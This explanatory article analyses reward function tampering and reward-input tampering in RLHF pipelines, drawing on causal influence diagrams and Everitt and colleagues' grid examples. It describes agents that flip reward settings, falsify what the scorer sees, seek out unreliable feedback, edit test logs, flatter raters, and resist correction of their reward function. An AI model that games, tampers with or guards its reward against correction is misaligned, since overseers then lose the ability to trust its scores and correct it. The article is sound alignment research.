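# Reward Function Tampering and Reward-Input Tampering in RLHF Pipelines

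## How RLHF scores outputs, and where a score can go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their outputs. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, receives a number after each one (the reward), and shifts towards the actions that received higher rewards. In chess, the reward can be calculated from the rules of the game, but there is no such rule for scoring a helpful answer or a good summary. RLHF developers therefore train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer and use its predictions as the reward.

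Scoring can fail through reward tampering, in which the system under training improperly influences the process that scores it. There are two kinds. Reward function tampering corrupts the function that computes the reward, while reward-input tampering corrupts the information that this function receives. Both ideas come from theoretical work on reward-seeking agents that act in a world and could, at least in principle, reach the mechanism that computes their reward. A language model in RLHF mostly just writes text, so applying either idea to it takes some care.

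### From comparisons to a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks the basic pipeline into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Then they optimise the language model, now called the policy, by sampling its responses and scoring them with the reward model. InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used roughly 10,000 examples for the instruction step, 100,000 prompts with paired responses for the reward model, and another 100,000 prompts for the optimisation.

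RLHF uses preference data because, as Lambert explains, nobody can write down a formula for what people want from a model's output. A rater sees a prompt x and two responses and picks the better one (y⁺) over the other (y⁻). The reward model, r(x, y), is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into a single number.

To connect scores with choices, developers borrow the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. It gives every item a hidden strength p and sets the chance that item i beats item j at p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). If the strength is e raised to the power of the score, this becomes

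P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training then adjusts the reward model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

In an invented example, a prompt asks how to stop a program that has hung. One response gives the right command in a single line, and the other is long and friendly but never gives the command. The rater picks the short one. Suppose the untrained reward model scores the short response 0.4 and the long one 1.2. The difference is −0.8, so the model assigns the rater's choice a probability of σ(−0.8) = 0.31, and the loss is 1.17. The update raises the short response's score and lowers the long one's. If the scores later in training are 1.5 and −0.5, the difference is 2.0, the probability is 0.88 and the loss has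 dropped to 0.13.

Adding 10 to both scores would change none of these figures. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that the Bradley-Terry loss fixes only the differences between scores. A score of 1.5 therefore means nothing on its own. The rater's choice is the only fact about the world in the formula, so if the rater had preferred a command that does not work, the loss would have pushed that command's score up.

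### Training the policy against the score

In the last step the developers adjust the policy π to maximise

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) )

The first term is the average score over prompts from a dataset and responses that the policy samples. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model π₀, usually the instruction-following model that the run started from. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it is the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over the policy's responses. It is large when the policy puts a lot of probability on text that the reference model would hardly ever produce, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is included because hard optimisation against a reward model can produce repeated text, sudden changes of language or strings of special characters.

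Some more invented numbers show where the penalty works and where it fails. Suppose β is 0.1. A plain, correct answer scores 1.5 and has a log ratio of 3, meaning the policy is now about twenty times as likely to produce it as the reference model was. The penalty is 0.3, so the net value is 1.2. A string of odd tokens happens to score 3.0, but its log ratio is 30, so its net value is zero. A wordy, flattering answer scores 2.5 with a log ratio of 2, and its net value of 2.3 is the highest of the three. The penalty measures distance from the reference model, not quality, so it barely lowers the score of an answer that the reward model overrates if the reference model was already prone to write it.

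RLHF is an odd sort of reinforcement learning, and the differences matter for tampering. In the textbook setting the reward is a fixed part of the environment, and each action changes the state in which the agent takes its next one. In RLHF, as Lambert sets out, the developers build the reward themselves, the response normally has no effect on which prompt comes next, and one score covers the whole response. The policy has a single move. (Training over several turns, or with tools, loosens this.)

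### What computes the score in current systems

A learned reward model is now one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists three regimes for post-training (the training that follows a model's initial training on bulk text): human feedback, verifiable rewards and rubrics. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, for instance against the known solution to a math problem. With rubrics, another language model grades the response against written criteria, and the training code combines the grades into one number.

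Developers combine different kinds of scorers. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a language model trained with rule-based checkers for logic, instruction following and code, model-based verifiers for science and mathematics, and, for tasks where nothing can be checked, a reward model that compares each response with a fixed reference response. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a similar mix, on the grounds that rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict what a software environment will return, using a reward that weights a judge's score against a programmatic check at nine to one. The check is included to limit reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

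The implemented reward function is everything that turns an input into the number the policy trains on, including the weights, the judge's prompt and any normalisation of the result. "The reward model" is too narrow a name for all these parts.

### Intended and observed reward

Suppose a school wants to mark pupils on how well they carry out an experiment. The teacher cannot watch thirty benches at once, so the school marks the written reports instead. The intended reward is the mark the school would give if it knew everything that happened at the bench. The observed reward is the mark given to the report, which goes into the pupil's record.

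In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish intended rewards, which encourage completion of the task the designers had in mind, from observed rewards, which the agent receives. RLHF updates the policy on the observed reward alone. The intended reward is not in the code, and developers can only estimate it with fresh human ratings or other evaluations.

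During training, the reward model's score tends to keep climbing while performance on other evaluations rises and then declines. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples, because here the policy really does get better at earning the score, but the score was never quite the right measure. His example is an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. When a user reported feeling like both a god and a prophet, the model replied with admiration. He argues that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when it gives too much weight to sounding supportive or confident and too little to accuracy.

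### Causal influence diagrams

A gap between the two rewards does not show where the fault lies, or whether the set-up gives the policy an incentive to widen it. Researchers can study the incentive with a causal influence diagram, which *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines as a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Decision nodes, drawn as squares, represent what the agent chooses. Utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, represent what it maximises, and chance nodes, drawn as circles, represent everything else. An arrow into a decision node shows what information is available when the agent chooses. Any other arrow means that one thing can causally affect another.

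Their running example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and posts and opinions together affect the clicks. Does the system have a reason to change people's opinions? The paper gives the question an exact form. There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy π*,

E[ U(X_d) | what the agent observes ] ≠ E[ U | what the agent observes ]

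with both averages taken under π*. U is the total utility. U(X_d) is the utility that would result if X alone took the value it would have had under some decision d, while everything else ran as before. Put less formally: if the agent could use its decision to move X and nothing but X, would the choice make any difference to its reward?

We can rule out such an incentive without computing these averages. The paper proves that a diagram with one decision admits an incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision, through X, to a utility node. One direction of the proof is fairly intuitive. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the utility, so changing X gains nothing. In the recommender, the user's opinions after seeing the posts lie on a path from posts to clicks. Controlling the user's earlier opinions would also be useful, but they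 are not on such a path because the posts cannot affect them.

The diagram also suggests that designers could reward the system for clicks predicted by a separately trained model instead of real clicks, so that changed opinions no longer lead to reward. This works only if the model predicts what the original user would have clicked on. If its predictions reflect the effects of earlier posts, changed opinions can lead to reward again.

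In the other half of the theorem, "admits" means only that some set of numbers consistent with the arrows would produce the incentive. The real numbers may not, because an arrow from X to Y means that Y can depend on X, and Y may not actually depend on X at all. So, as Everitt and colleagues stress in the reward tampering paper, a diagram can establish that an incentive is absent but never that one is present. An incentive in this sense also doesn't imply a scheming policy. It describes what would raise the reward, and training can drift along such a path without the policy representing it at all.

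### Three places where the score can fail

The one-decision theorem fits RLHF well because a standard RLHF episode consists of a single decision. In the diagram, a circle on the left represents the prompt, and an information arrow runs from it to a square representing the response. Both have arrows to a circle representing the input, which is what the implemented reward function receives. Two more circles also have arrows to the input. One represents the facts of the task, such as whether the program runs or whether the article cited in the answer exists, and the other represents how accurately the input reflects those facts. The facts affect the score only to the extent that the input reflects them. A final circle represents the implemented reward function, and a diamond represents the observed reward, with arrows from the input and the implemented reward function.

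If an arrow ran from the response to the implemented reward function, the policy could raise its reward by changing what counts as a good answer. Developers usually keep the reward model's weights fixed while they optimise the policy against it. To the extent that this removes the arrow, the path rule excludes the incentive to change the function during that round of training. A reward function that its designers got wrong is a separate problem, because the policy did not cause the error.

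The input to a reward function can be wrong even when the function itself is unchanged. For example, a coding agent might be able to edit the log of test results before a judge reads it. The agent can then affect its reward by changing how accurately the log reports those results. The judge may apply its criteria perfectly to the log and still give full marks to a broken program.

Scoring can also fail without any extra arrow in the diagram. Suppose a pupil hands in a fluent, confident report with an arithmetic mistake, and the teacher misses it. The marking scheme is intact and the report contains everything the teacher needs to catch the mistake, so the fault lies in the teacher's judgement. This kind of *reward hacking* has more than one cause, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two of them experimentally. With a weak judge, the training reward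 rose while scores from a reference panel of judges levelled off. A stronger judge did not fix the problem, because the rubric had gaps. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. In the diagram, these failures occur on the path from response to input to reward. Good answers get their scores along the same path, so designers cannot remove it without removing the training signal.

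That leaves the boundary between a corrupted input and a misjudged one unclear. In RLHF the response is most of what the reward model receives, so the policy changes the input every time it writes, and over many updates the optimisation can find text that a frozen reward model overrates. One could call this reward-input tampering, because the text no longer tracks the quality of the answer in the way the designers assumed, or equally an adversarial-input failure, in which the input contains everything needed for a correct score and the reward model gets it wrong. Which description is formally right, how can an engineer tell which failure a pipeline has, and does the answer change what the engineer should fix?

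## The two kinds of tampering as agent theory defines them

Everitt and colleagues define both kinds of tampering for an agent that acts over many time steps. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of such an agent. At each time step t, the world is in a state S_t, the agent takes an action A_t, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent tries to maximize the sum of these numbers over an episode. To represent tampering, they add a part to the world that the agent can affect. This part controls either how the reward function evaluates the world or what information about the world the reward function receives.

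Their running example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The designers want diamonds in a goal area and no rocks there, so at each step the reward is

R_t = (diamonds in the goal area) − (rocks in the goal area)

### Changing the reward function

In one variant of the grid, a program running somewhere in the agent's world computes the reward, and the agent can reach two of the program's settings:

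R_t = Θ^R_diamond · (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ^R_rock · (rocks in the goal area)

The settings start at Θ^R_diamond = 1 and Θ^R_rock = −1, which gives the formula the designers wanted. Each setting has its own tile, and stepping on it flips the setting between +1 and −1.

A standard agent maximises the reward it receives, so its best plan is to flip the rock setting and then fill the goal area with both rocks and diamonds. In an invented example, an episode lasts 20 steps and has one diamond and one rock. An honest agent gets the diamond into the goal area at step 5 and earns 1 per step from then on, for a total of 16. A tampering agent makes a detour over the rock tile, gets the diamond in at step 8 and the rock in at step 10, and earns 1 + 1 + 11 × 2 = 24. Under the designers' original formula, the tampering plan scores only 2, because the rock cancels out the diamond from step 10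 onwards.

In general form, the observed reward is

R_t = R(S_t; Θ^R_t)

S_t now covers everything except the reward function's settings, which are in the reward parameter Θ^R_t. The agent's action can affect the parameter's next value, so the model includes an update distribution, P(Θ^R_{t+1} | S_t, Θ^R_t, A_t). If nobody could change the reward function, this distribution would assign probability 1 to the old value.

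In the causal influence diagram, an action can then affect later reward in two ways. It can change the state, as when the agent delivers a diamond, or it can change the reward parameter. The second path can give the agent an incentive to tamper, though an agent whose reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state would gain nothing by changing it.

Most of the paper's other examples are hypothetical, but some have a real basis. For example, some versions of a Super Mario game contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code with the right sequence of moves. An agent that found the bug could set its score to any value.

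Everitt and colleagues classify changes to the reward parameter as tampering, correction or accident according to their source. A developer fixing a bug in the reward program is making a correction, while a hardware fault that corrupts the program is an accident. Even a change that starts with the agent may be acceptable. Suppose a robot asks its owner whether she wants the rocks moved, and her answer updates the reward function. The robot has influenced the function, but in a way its designers intended. If it had worded the question so that she was bound to say yes, the diagram would have the same arrow. Reward function tampering is *inappropriate* influence, and the diagram does not show which influence is inappropriate, so to apply the definition someone has to state the conditions under which a change to the function is intended.

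### Judging the future by the current function

Designers could isolate or encrypt the reward program, but Everitt and colleagues do not expect such defences to hold against increasingly capable agents. They propose changing what the agent maximises instead. When a standard agent plans at time t, it adds up R(S_k; Θ^R_k) over the future steps k, so it scores each future state with the reward function in force at that step. A current-reward-function optimiser adds up R(S_k; Θ^R_t), scoring every future state with the function it has at time t. In the invented example, the honest plan is worth 16 to both agents, while the tampering plan is worth 24 to the standard agent and 2 to the current-function agent.

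The paper traces this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose *Gödel Machines* (2003) described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only once it has proved that the rewrite is useful according to a utility function already written into it. Daniel Dewey proposed a related design, the observation-utility maximiser, in 2011. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that an ordinary reinforcement learner tries to predict its reward function, whereas Dewey's agent works with estimates of a utility function. Dewey's design removes the problem of an advanced reinforcement learner that may work against every attempt to stop it from seizing its reward signal.

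The remedy requires what Everitt and colleagues call query access, which means the agent can evaluate the current reward function on states it has not visited. This is often feasible, since the reward function is usually a computer program, but the states the agent imagines have to be in a form the program accepts.

A planning agent can still learn to tamper if, like many, it learns to predict reward from the rewards it has received. If such an agent steps on the rock tile by accident and is then rewarded for a rock, a good predictor will learn that flipping the setting increases reward. Maximising predicted reward can look very similar to maximising the current reward function, but only the agent that maximises predicted reward learns to value tampering.

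A further difficulty is that if the function does change, the agent's later actions will follow the new function, and its current plan may depend on those actions. In the paper's example, the function rewards rocks and diamonds up to some time and only diamonds afterwards. The agent would carry rocks into the goal area and then carry them out again to make room. The paper calls this time inconsistency and considers two ways of handling it.

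A *time-inconsistency-considering* agent (time-inconsistency-aware in the 2019 version) takes into account that if its reward function changes, its later actions will follow the new one. It works backwards from the end of the episode, finding what it would do at each step under each possible function, and then picks the present action that leads to the best result by the current function. This agent has an incentive to *preserve* its reward function. In the diagram, the path runs from the present action to the next reward parameter, then to the next action, and then through the state to a reward computed by the original function. The agent will therefore avoid the rock tile and guard the settings against intruders, but it will also try to stop its designers from correcting the function.

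A *time-inconsistency-ignoring* agent (called time-inconsistency-unaware in 2019) plans as though all its later actions will follow the current reward function. This assumption is false if the function changes, so the paper draws one diagram of the world and another of the agent's beliefs. In the diagram of its beliefs, no path leads from a future reward parameter to the reward it is maximising, so the agent has no incentive to tamper with the function or resist correction.

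On another layout of the grid, the shortest route to the diamond might cross the rock tile and get the diamond into the goal area at step 3. The ignoring agent expects 18 points instead of 16, so it takes this route. Crossing the tile flips the rock setting, and from then on the agent's actions follow a function that rewards rocks. A considering agent would foresee this and go around the tile. The ignoring agent has no *incentive* to change the function, but changes it as a side effect.

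The result for the ignoring agent assumes that two arrows are missing from the diagram. A past reward function must not directly affect the next state, and the current function's score must depend only on the state, not on what the reward function later becomes. Either assumption can fail. For instance, when agents can read one another's code, an agent may get better contracts by changing its own reward function, which makes the change itself useful.

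An agent that accepts correction may also fall short of what a designer wants. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that can start an unstoppable diamond-making process. Its user wants a million diamonds and no more, and the agent can predict that the user will change its reward function once they exist. An ignoring agent starts the process anyway, because its current reward function rewards diamonds and it gives no weight to the later correction. It also would not repair a broken channel for corrections unless its reward function rewarded the repair.

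### When the function comes from feedback

So far the reward function has been a program with settings. A developer can also train it on people's feedback while the agent is acting. If D_t is the feedback at time t, a reward model RM turns all the data so far into a reward parameter:

Θ^R_t = RM(D_1, …, D_t)

An agent that can influence the data its reward model learns from can influence its reward function without touching the code. Everitt and colleagues call this feedback tampering. The 2019 version of their paper treats it as a third subtype of reward tampering, alongside reward function tampering and reward-input tampering. The 2021 revision keeps only those two subtypes and places feedback tampering under reward function tampering. This follows the causal structure, since the feedback affects the reward only through the function learned from it.

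The corresponding grid has an expert and a fool. The user's real preferences, Θ*_diamond and Θ*_rock, are each +1 or −1, and the agent does not know them. The expert reports them correctly, the fool always reports +1 for both, and the reward model uses the answers of whichever one the agent asks. If there is one diamond and one rock, and all four combinations of preferences are equally likely, an agent that asks the expert and delivers only what the user wants earns an average of 1 per step. An agent that asks the fool and delivers both always earns 2 per step, so a standard agent will usually ask the fool. The average value to the user is then 0.

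An agent that considers time inconsistency does worse here. If the expert and the fool chase it to give it their feedback, it runs from both to keep its original reward function. Once one of them catches it, it flees only from the other, even if that is the expert. An agent that ignores time inconsistency has no reason to seek out or avoid either of them. It ends up with good feedback only if it is more likely to run into the expert by chance, which the paper says designers should ensure.

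Two other designs change how the agent uses the data. In *uninfluenceable* reward modelling, the reward depends on the user's real preferences, which the agent never sees, and the feedback is only evidence about them. The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. Such an agent cannot plan to move its beliefs in a chosen direction, because the average of the beliefs it expects to hold later equals its current belief. If it knows that the fool always reports +1, it learns nothing from asking him. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies the same idea to an ordinary reward signal, which its agent uses to infer the true utility function.

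The agent's behavior then depends on the likelihood, the probability of each piece of feedback given the user's preferences and the state of the world. The designers have to specify it, because the agent never observes the preferences and so cannot learn it from data. If they treat the fool's feedback as being as reliable as the expert's, the agent may ask both and average their answers. *Embedded Agency* raises a similar worry about Dewey's design, arguing that it remains hard to specify a learning process that causes no other problems and that an agent might have reason to drug people because doing so would make its job easier.

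*Counterfactual* reward modelling trains the reward function on the feedback the user would have given if the agent had followed a policy known to be safe. The safe policy stays in the left half of the grid, where it can meet only the expert. The agent can still visit the fool, but what he tells it does not affect the reward function. The reward model can treat the data as accurate, provided the agent's causal model of the world is good enough to predict what would have happened under the safe policy.

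### Changing what the function sees

An agent can also corrupt the information that the reward function receives, without changing the function or its training data. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) formalized this problem by placing a *delusion box* between an agent and its world. The box runs a program written by the agent on each observation from the world and passes the result to the agent. The agent can therefore make itself observe anything.

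They worked out when an agent that maximises reward would use the box. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to having such a box, let 1 be the largest possible reward, and let r be the average reward the agent expects if it has a box and leaves it alone. Programming the box to output 1 is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P · r + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that a world without a box pays the maximum. The box is the better choice once

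P > 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.5, the agent uses the box once it is two-thirds sure that it has one. If r is 0.9, it has to be about 91% sure.

Protecting the reward function does not stop an agent from tampering with its inputs. Ring and Orseau also considered a goal-seeking agent, whose goal is part of its own utility function but depends only on what it observes. This agent also uses the delusion box, programming it to show that the goal has been reached. A prediction-seeking agent uses the box to produce observations that are easy to predict. Of the four agents they studied, only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing about the world from fake observations. They note that a Gödel machine would not prevent the problem either, because Schmidhuber's typical utility function adds up reward inputs, and the machine can corrupt those inputs while keeping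 the function intact.

Everitt and colleagues model the problem with an observation function, the relationship between the state of the world and what the reward function receives:

O_t = O(S_t; Θ^O_t) and R_t = R(O_t)

The parameter Θ^O_t determines how the state appears in the observation, and the agent's actions can affect this parameter. The incentive to tamper corresponds to a path from an action to the next Θ^O, then to the observation, and then to the reward.

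In this version of the grid, the reward function receives a view of only the agent's tile and the eight around it. It counts the diamonds that appear to be in the goal area and subtracts the rocks that appear to be there. Each visit to one special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, and each visit to another adds a fake rock. The fake objects move with the agent and hide whatever is behind them.

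A standard agent visits the fake-diamond tile until all nine positions show diamonds and then walks to the goal area. If four of the nine positions fall inside that area, it earns 4 per step without moving any diamonds. Because the agent shares the reward function's camera, it can no longer see its surroundings either, so it should memorise the route beforehand. This gives it some reason to keep the view accurate. If the agent and the reward function have separate cameras, the agent no longer has that reason and can falsify the reward function's view completely.

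### The relation that counts

A camera with a picture taped in front of it still works correctly. The picture is now part of the world, so anyone who knew the full state of the world, including the picture, could predict the camera's image exactly as before. If we defined input tampering as breaking the relation between the input and the state of the world, the definition would therefore miss this case.

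The relation between the image and the diamonds has changed. The grid model captures this by separating S, the positions of the agent, rocks and diamonds, from Θ^O, which describes which parts of the view are fake. Reward-input tampering is a change in how the input tracks the features that matter for the task. If the designer had instead included the fake diamonds in S, the same events would not count as tampering.

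Harmless actions also change this relation. Whenever the agent moves, it sees a different set of nine tiles, and the image becomes more or less informative about the goal area. The 2021 revision therefore counts a change as reward-input tampering only if it goes beyond the range the designers intended. That range includes moving around, which they expected the agent to do, but not taping pictures to the lens. As with the function, the diagram shows where influence is possible, but whether that influence is tampering depends on the designers' intentions.

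In one of the paper's real cases, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object while people judged its performance from what they saw. It learned to position itself so that it only appeared to be holding the object. This made the image a less reliable indicator of whether the hand had grasped the object, even though the hand altered neither the camera nor the judges. It did this through its own movement, which the designers wanted the agent to control.

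### Rewarding histories and beliefs

The remedy for function tampering cannot be applied directly to input tampering. A designer can give the agent the current reward function because it is usually a program on a nearby computer. The relationship between the world and a camera image is far more complicated and mostly outside the designer's control, so the designer has no equally simple way to have the agent plan with the *current observation function*.

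The 2021 revision therefore uses history-based rewards, where the reward function receives the record of past actions and observations instead of just the latest observation. On the grid, the record would include nine visits to the fake-diamond tile before the goal area appeared to fill with diamonds, and a suitable reward function could give those diamonds no value. This works only if the record contains signs of the tampering and the function uses them correctly. If an honest history and a corrupt one look identical, no function of the history can assign them different rewards. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge more generally that corrupted observations can sometimes make it impossible to work out the true state, however much data there is.

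Bill Hibbard proposed belief-based rewards (called model-based rewards in the 2019 version), in which the reward function scores the agent's beliefs about the state. An agent planning with observation-based rewards predicts future observations and adds up R(O_k), whereas one planning with belief-based rewards predicts future states and adds up R(S_k). If the second agent's model of the grid is accurate, it predicts that taping nine pictures to the camera puts no diamonds in the goal area, so that plan gets no reward, while delivering one real diamond gets a reward of 1 per step.

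In the diagram of this agent's beliefs, every path from the observation function to the reward passes through the agent's later actions. The agent therefore gains from influencing its observations only if this makes them more informative and improves those actions, so it has no reason to make the observations misleadingly favorable.

This protection has several conditions. First, the agent needs a good model of its world. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts this requirement because a bad model causes simpler disasters first. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself. Second, the reward function must be able to read the agent's beliefs, which may not be in a form that people can interpret and may change as the agent learns. Third, the reward function must pick out the right beliefs. The agent's model will probably represent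 both diamonds and pictures of diamonds, perhaps with no clear boundary between them, and a reward attached to the wrong concept would bring the problem back.

Everitt and colleagues argue that rewarding beliefs does not encourage their agents to deceive themselves, because the agents choose actions by what they believe now about the future, not by what they will believe later. An agent that considers erasing an awkward fact from its memory can predict that the fact will still be true, so it gains nothing by erasing it. A designer who rewarded the agent's future beliefs would give it an incentive to deceive itself, like someone who enters a machine that makes the world seem perfect.

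The argument also depends on what we count as the agent. A policy trained inside a learned world model often finds plans that score well in the model but fail in reality. Everitt and colleagues say this is compatible with their result, which treats the policy and the world model as one agent. If we count only the policy as the agent, the world model becomes part of its environment, and the policy can have an incentive to exploit it.

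### Where gaming fits

The introduction to the 2021 revision distinguishes gaming, in which an agent exploits a mistake in the reward process without changing the process, from reward tampering, in which the agent changes the process. Yet the fourth section describes reward-input tampering as one kind of gaming among others. The 2019 version already contains both positions.

The same act can count as tampering or as gaming, depending on whether we consider the full reward expression, R( O(S_t; Θ^O_t); Θ^R_t ), or only the function R. The full expression maps the facts of the task to a number. An agent that tapes a picture to the camera changes Θ^O, so the same diamonds in the same places now produce a different reward. In this sense, the agent has tampered with the process. But R still gives every image the same score as before. If we consider only R, the agent has gamed a badly designed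 function that rewards the appearance of diamonds whether or not they are real.

Other gaming changes neither parameter. The paper describes a lift, adapted from a standard reinforcement learning textbook, whose reward falls with the total time people spend waiting for it. The lift picks everyone up promptly but never lets them out. It reports waiting times accurately and leaves the reward function as its designers wrote it, but that function rewards the wrong thing. Belief-based rewards would not prevent this, because the lift can have true beliefs about how long people waited. Everitt and colleagues accept this limit and suggest that continued user feedback may help by correcting the function when it rewards bad behaviour.

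A failure classed as gaming can therefore still be reward-input tampering, and the boundary between input tampering and other kinds of gaming is not always clear. Among its examples of input tampering, the 2019 version cites an experiment in which researchers stuck pieces of tape on a stop sign. People still saw a stop sign with a little graffiti, but a neural network confidently classified it as a speed limit sign. The paper then describes a hypothetical factory robot that puts coloured tape around the building until its reward function registers all the boxes as being in the right place. The robot has altered the scene, as input tampering requires. But if the tape works as it did on the sign, a person could still tell from the image exactly where the boxes are, and the neural network has misread an input that contains the right answer.

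## Checking what a frozen reward model rules out

A reward model is frozen when its weights stay the same while the policy trains against it. To see what this blocks, write θ for the policy's weights and φ for the reward model's. Leaving the KL penalty aside for now, training tries to raise the average score

J(θ) = Σ_x D(x) Σ_y π_θ(y|x) · r_φ(x, y)

where D(x) is the chance of drawing prompt x. Each update follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to θ raises J fastest. In this formula θ appears only in π_θ(y|x), the probability of the response. The score r_φ(x, y) is a fixed number for each prompt and response, so it acts as a constant in the derivative:

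∇_θ J = Σ_x D(x) Σ_y r_φ(x, y) · ∇_θ π_θ(y|x)

The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Substituting this turns the sum back into an average over responses that the policy samples:

∇_θ J = E[ r_φ(x, y) · ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x) ]

*CompassJudger-2* (2025) derives the same formula for a language model that learns to judge answers. The score is only a multiplier in this formula. As Lambert explains, a positive multiplier makes a response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

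If the policy could change φ, the chain rule would add the term (∂r/∂φ) · (dφ/dθ) to the gradient. The first factor is how much the score changes when the reward model changes, and the second is how much the policy changes the reward model. Freezing φ makes the second factor zero, so no path runs from the response through φ to the observed reward, and the policy has no incentive to tamper with φ during the round. This holds even if the reward model scores flattery too highly, though the gradient will then push the policy towards flattery.

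In an invented example, a policy answers two prompts in a row, each time flattering with probability p and otherwise answering honestly. Honest answers score 1 and flattering ones score φ, which starts at 0.5. With φ frozen, the expected total is 2 − p, so more flattery always lowers it. If a flattering first answer instead changes φ to 2 before the second answer is scored, the expected total becomes 2 − p + 1.5p². At p = 0.5, the frozen total falls at a rate of 1 as p increases, while the new total rises at a rate of 0.5. This difference of 1.5 comes entirely from the policy's effect on φ.

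Ordinary single-turn RLHF code would not pass this gain on to the policy, even if φ moved, because it credits each response only with that response's own score. The first flattering answer earns 0.5 where an honest one would have earned 1, so the update makes flattery less likely. But if the policy happens to flatter anyway and φ moves to 2, later updates will favour flattery. The policy then resembles the time-inconsistency-ignoring agent that walks across the rock tile, because it had no incentive to change the reward function but follows the new one. Checking a pipeline therefore involves asking both whether outputs can change any part of the scoring and whether an output's score includes the benefit of that change.

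The KL penalty complicates this slightly because it puts the policy's own weights into the score. Training code often subtracts β · log(π_θ(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) from the reward model's output and treats the result as the reward, which then depends on θ even though φ is frozen. The gradient in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) nevertheless has the same form as before, with the penalised score as the multiplier. The extra term would be −β · E[∇_θ log π_θ(y|x)], and this average is zero:

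E[ ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x) ] = Σ_y ∇_θ π_θ(y|x) = ∇_θ 1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible responses always add up to 1. The policy changes its own score as it trains, but only in the way the designers intended. A response loses reward as the policy becomes more likely to write it.

### Removing the opportunity or the motive

Under current-reward-function optimisation, the reward function can still be changed, but the agent has no incentive to change it because it evaluates every future outcome with its current function. Freezing the reward model removes the opportunity to change it but not the incentive. In a single-turn round with a frozen reward model, both designs maximise r_φ(x, y), and they differ only if something changes φ.

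Suppose a bug lets certain responses overwrite a setting in the scoring program. The training loop uses the program's output, so responses that trigger the bug get high scores and become more likely. A current-reward-function optimiser would evaluate the same plan with the old setting and find no gain in it. Freezing therefore protects a pipeline only as well as the pipeline prevents the policy from changing φ. That protection is fairly strong when the policy can only submit text to the scoring program. But an agent that can edit its own grading code can still change the reward function.

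If the developers want to correct the reward function, a time-inconsistency-considering agent would resist the correction, while a time-inconsistency-ignoring agent would accept it. Neither happens with a frozen reward model, because the developers have to end or interrupt the round to make the correction.

This delay can make training worse. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses what happens as the policy moves away from the responses on which the reward model was trained. A reward model that cannot represent people's preferences exactly can only approximate them, and the best approximation for the old responses is generally not the best one for the new responses. The estimated gradient then becomes inconsistent, so even with unlimited preference data from the old responses and unlimited policy training, the process may not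 reach the best policy. Developers therefore have good reasons to update φ, even though freezing it closes the path.

Everitt and colleagues prove their results for online reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns while acting in the environment that computes its reward, rather than for RLHF. They expect many of the results to carry over in some form to offline training, where agents gather data and learn in separate phases, but leave the details to later work. RLHF falls somewhere in between, since the policy samples new responses throughout a round but the reward model has usually learned from data collected earlier. Predictions about how a policy would treat its reward function over several rounds depend on the results carrying over, but the argument for freezing needs only the gradient formula and the one-decision theorem. Even in the online case, the type of agent can depend on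 the training algorithm. Citing other analyses, Everitt and colleagues suggest that, among standard reinforcement learning algorithms, some variants of SARSA may naturally take time inconsistency into account, while Q-learning may naturally ignore it.

### Parts of the scoring that can still move

Freezing the reward model's weights keeps φ constant, but the implemented reward function usually has other parts. The table lists the parts to check, and its answers assume that training credits each output only with its own score.

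| Part | Can outputs move it? | Does the gradient reward moving it? |
|---|---|---|
| Judge prompt or rubric | Only if someone, or some program, revises it in light of the outputs | Yes, if the revised version scores the same outputs; otherwise no |
| Normalisation within a group of responses | Yes | Only through a higher score relative to the group |
| Reference model | Only if developers replace it with a newer copy of the policy | No |
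| Ensemble weights | Only if the code sets them from the outputs | Yes, if an output affects the weights used to score it |
| Judge that shares weights with the policy | Yes, at every update | Only if the gradient passes through the judge, or the judge trains to give higher scores |

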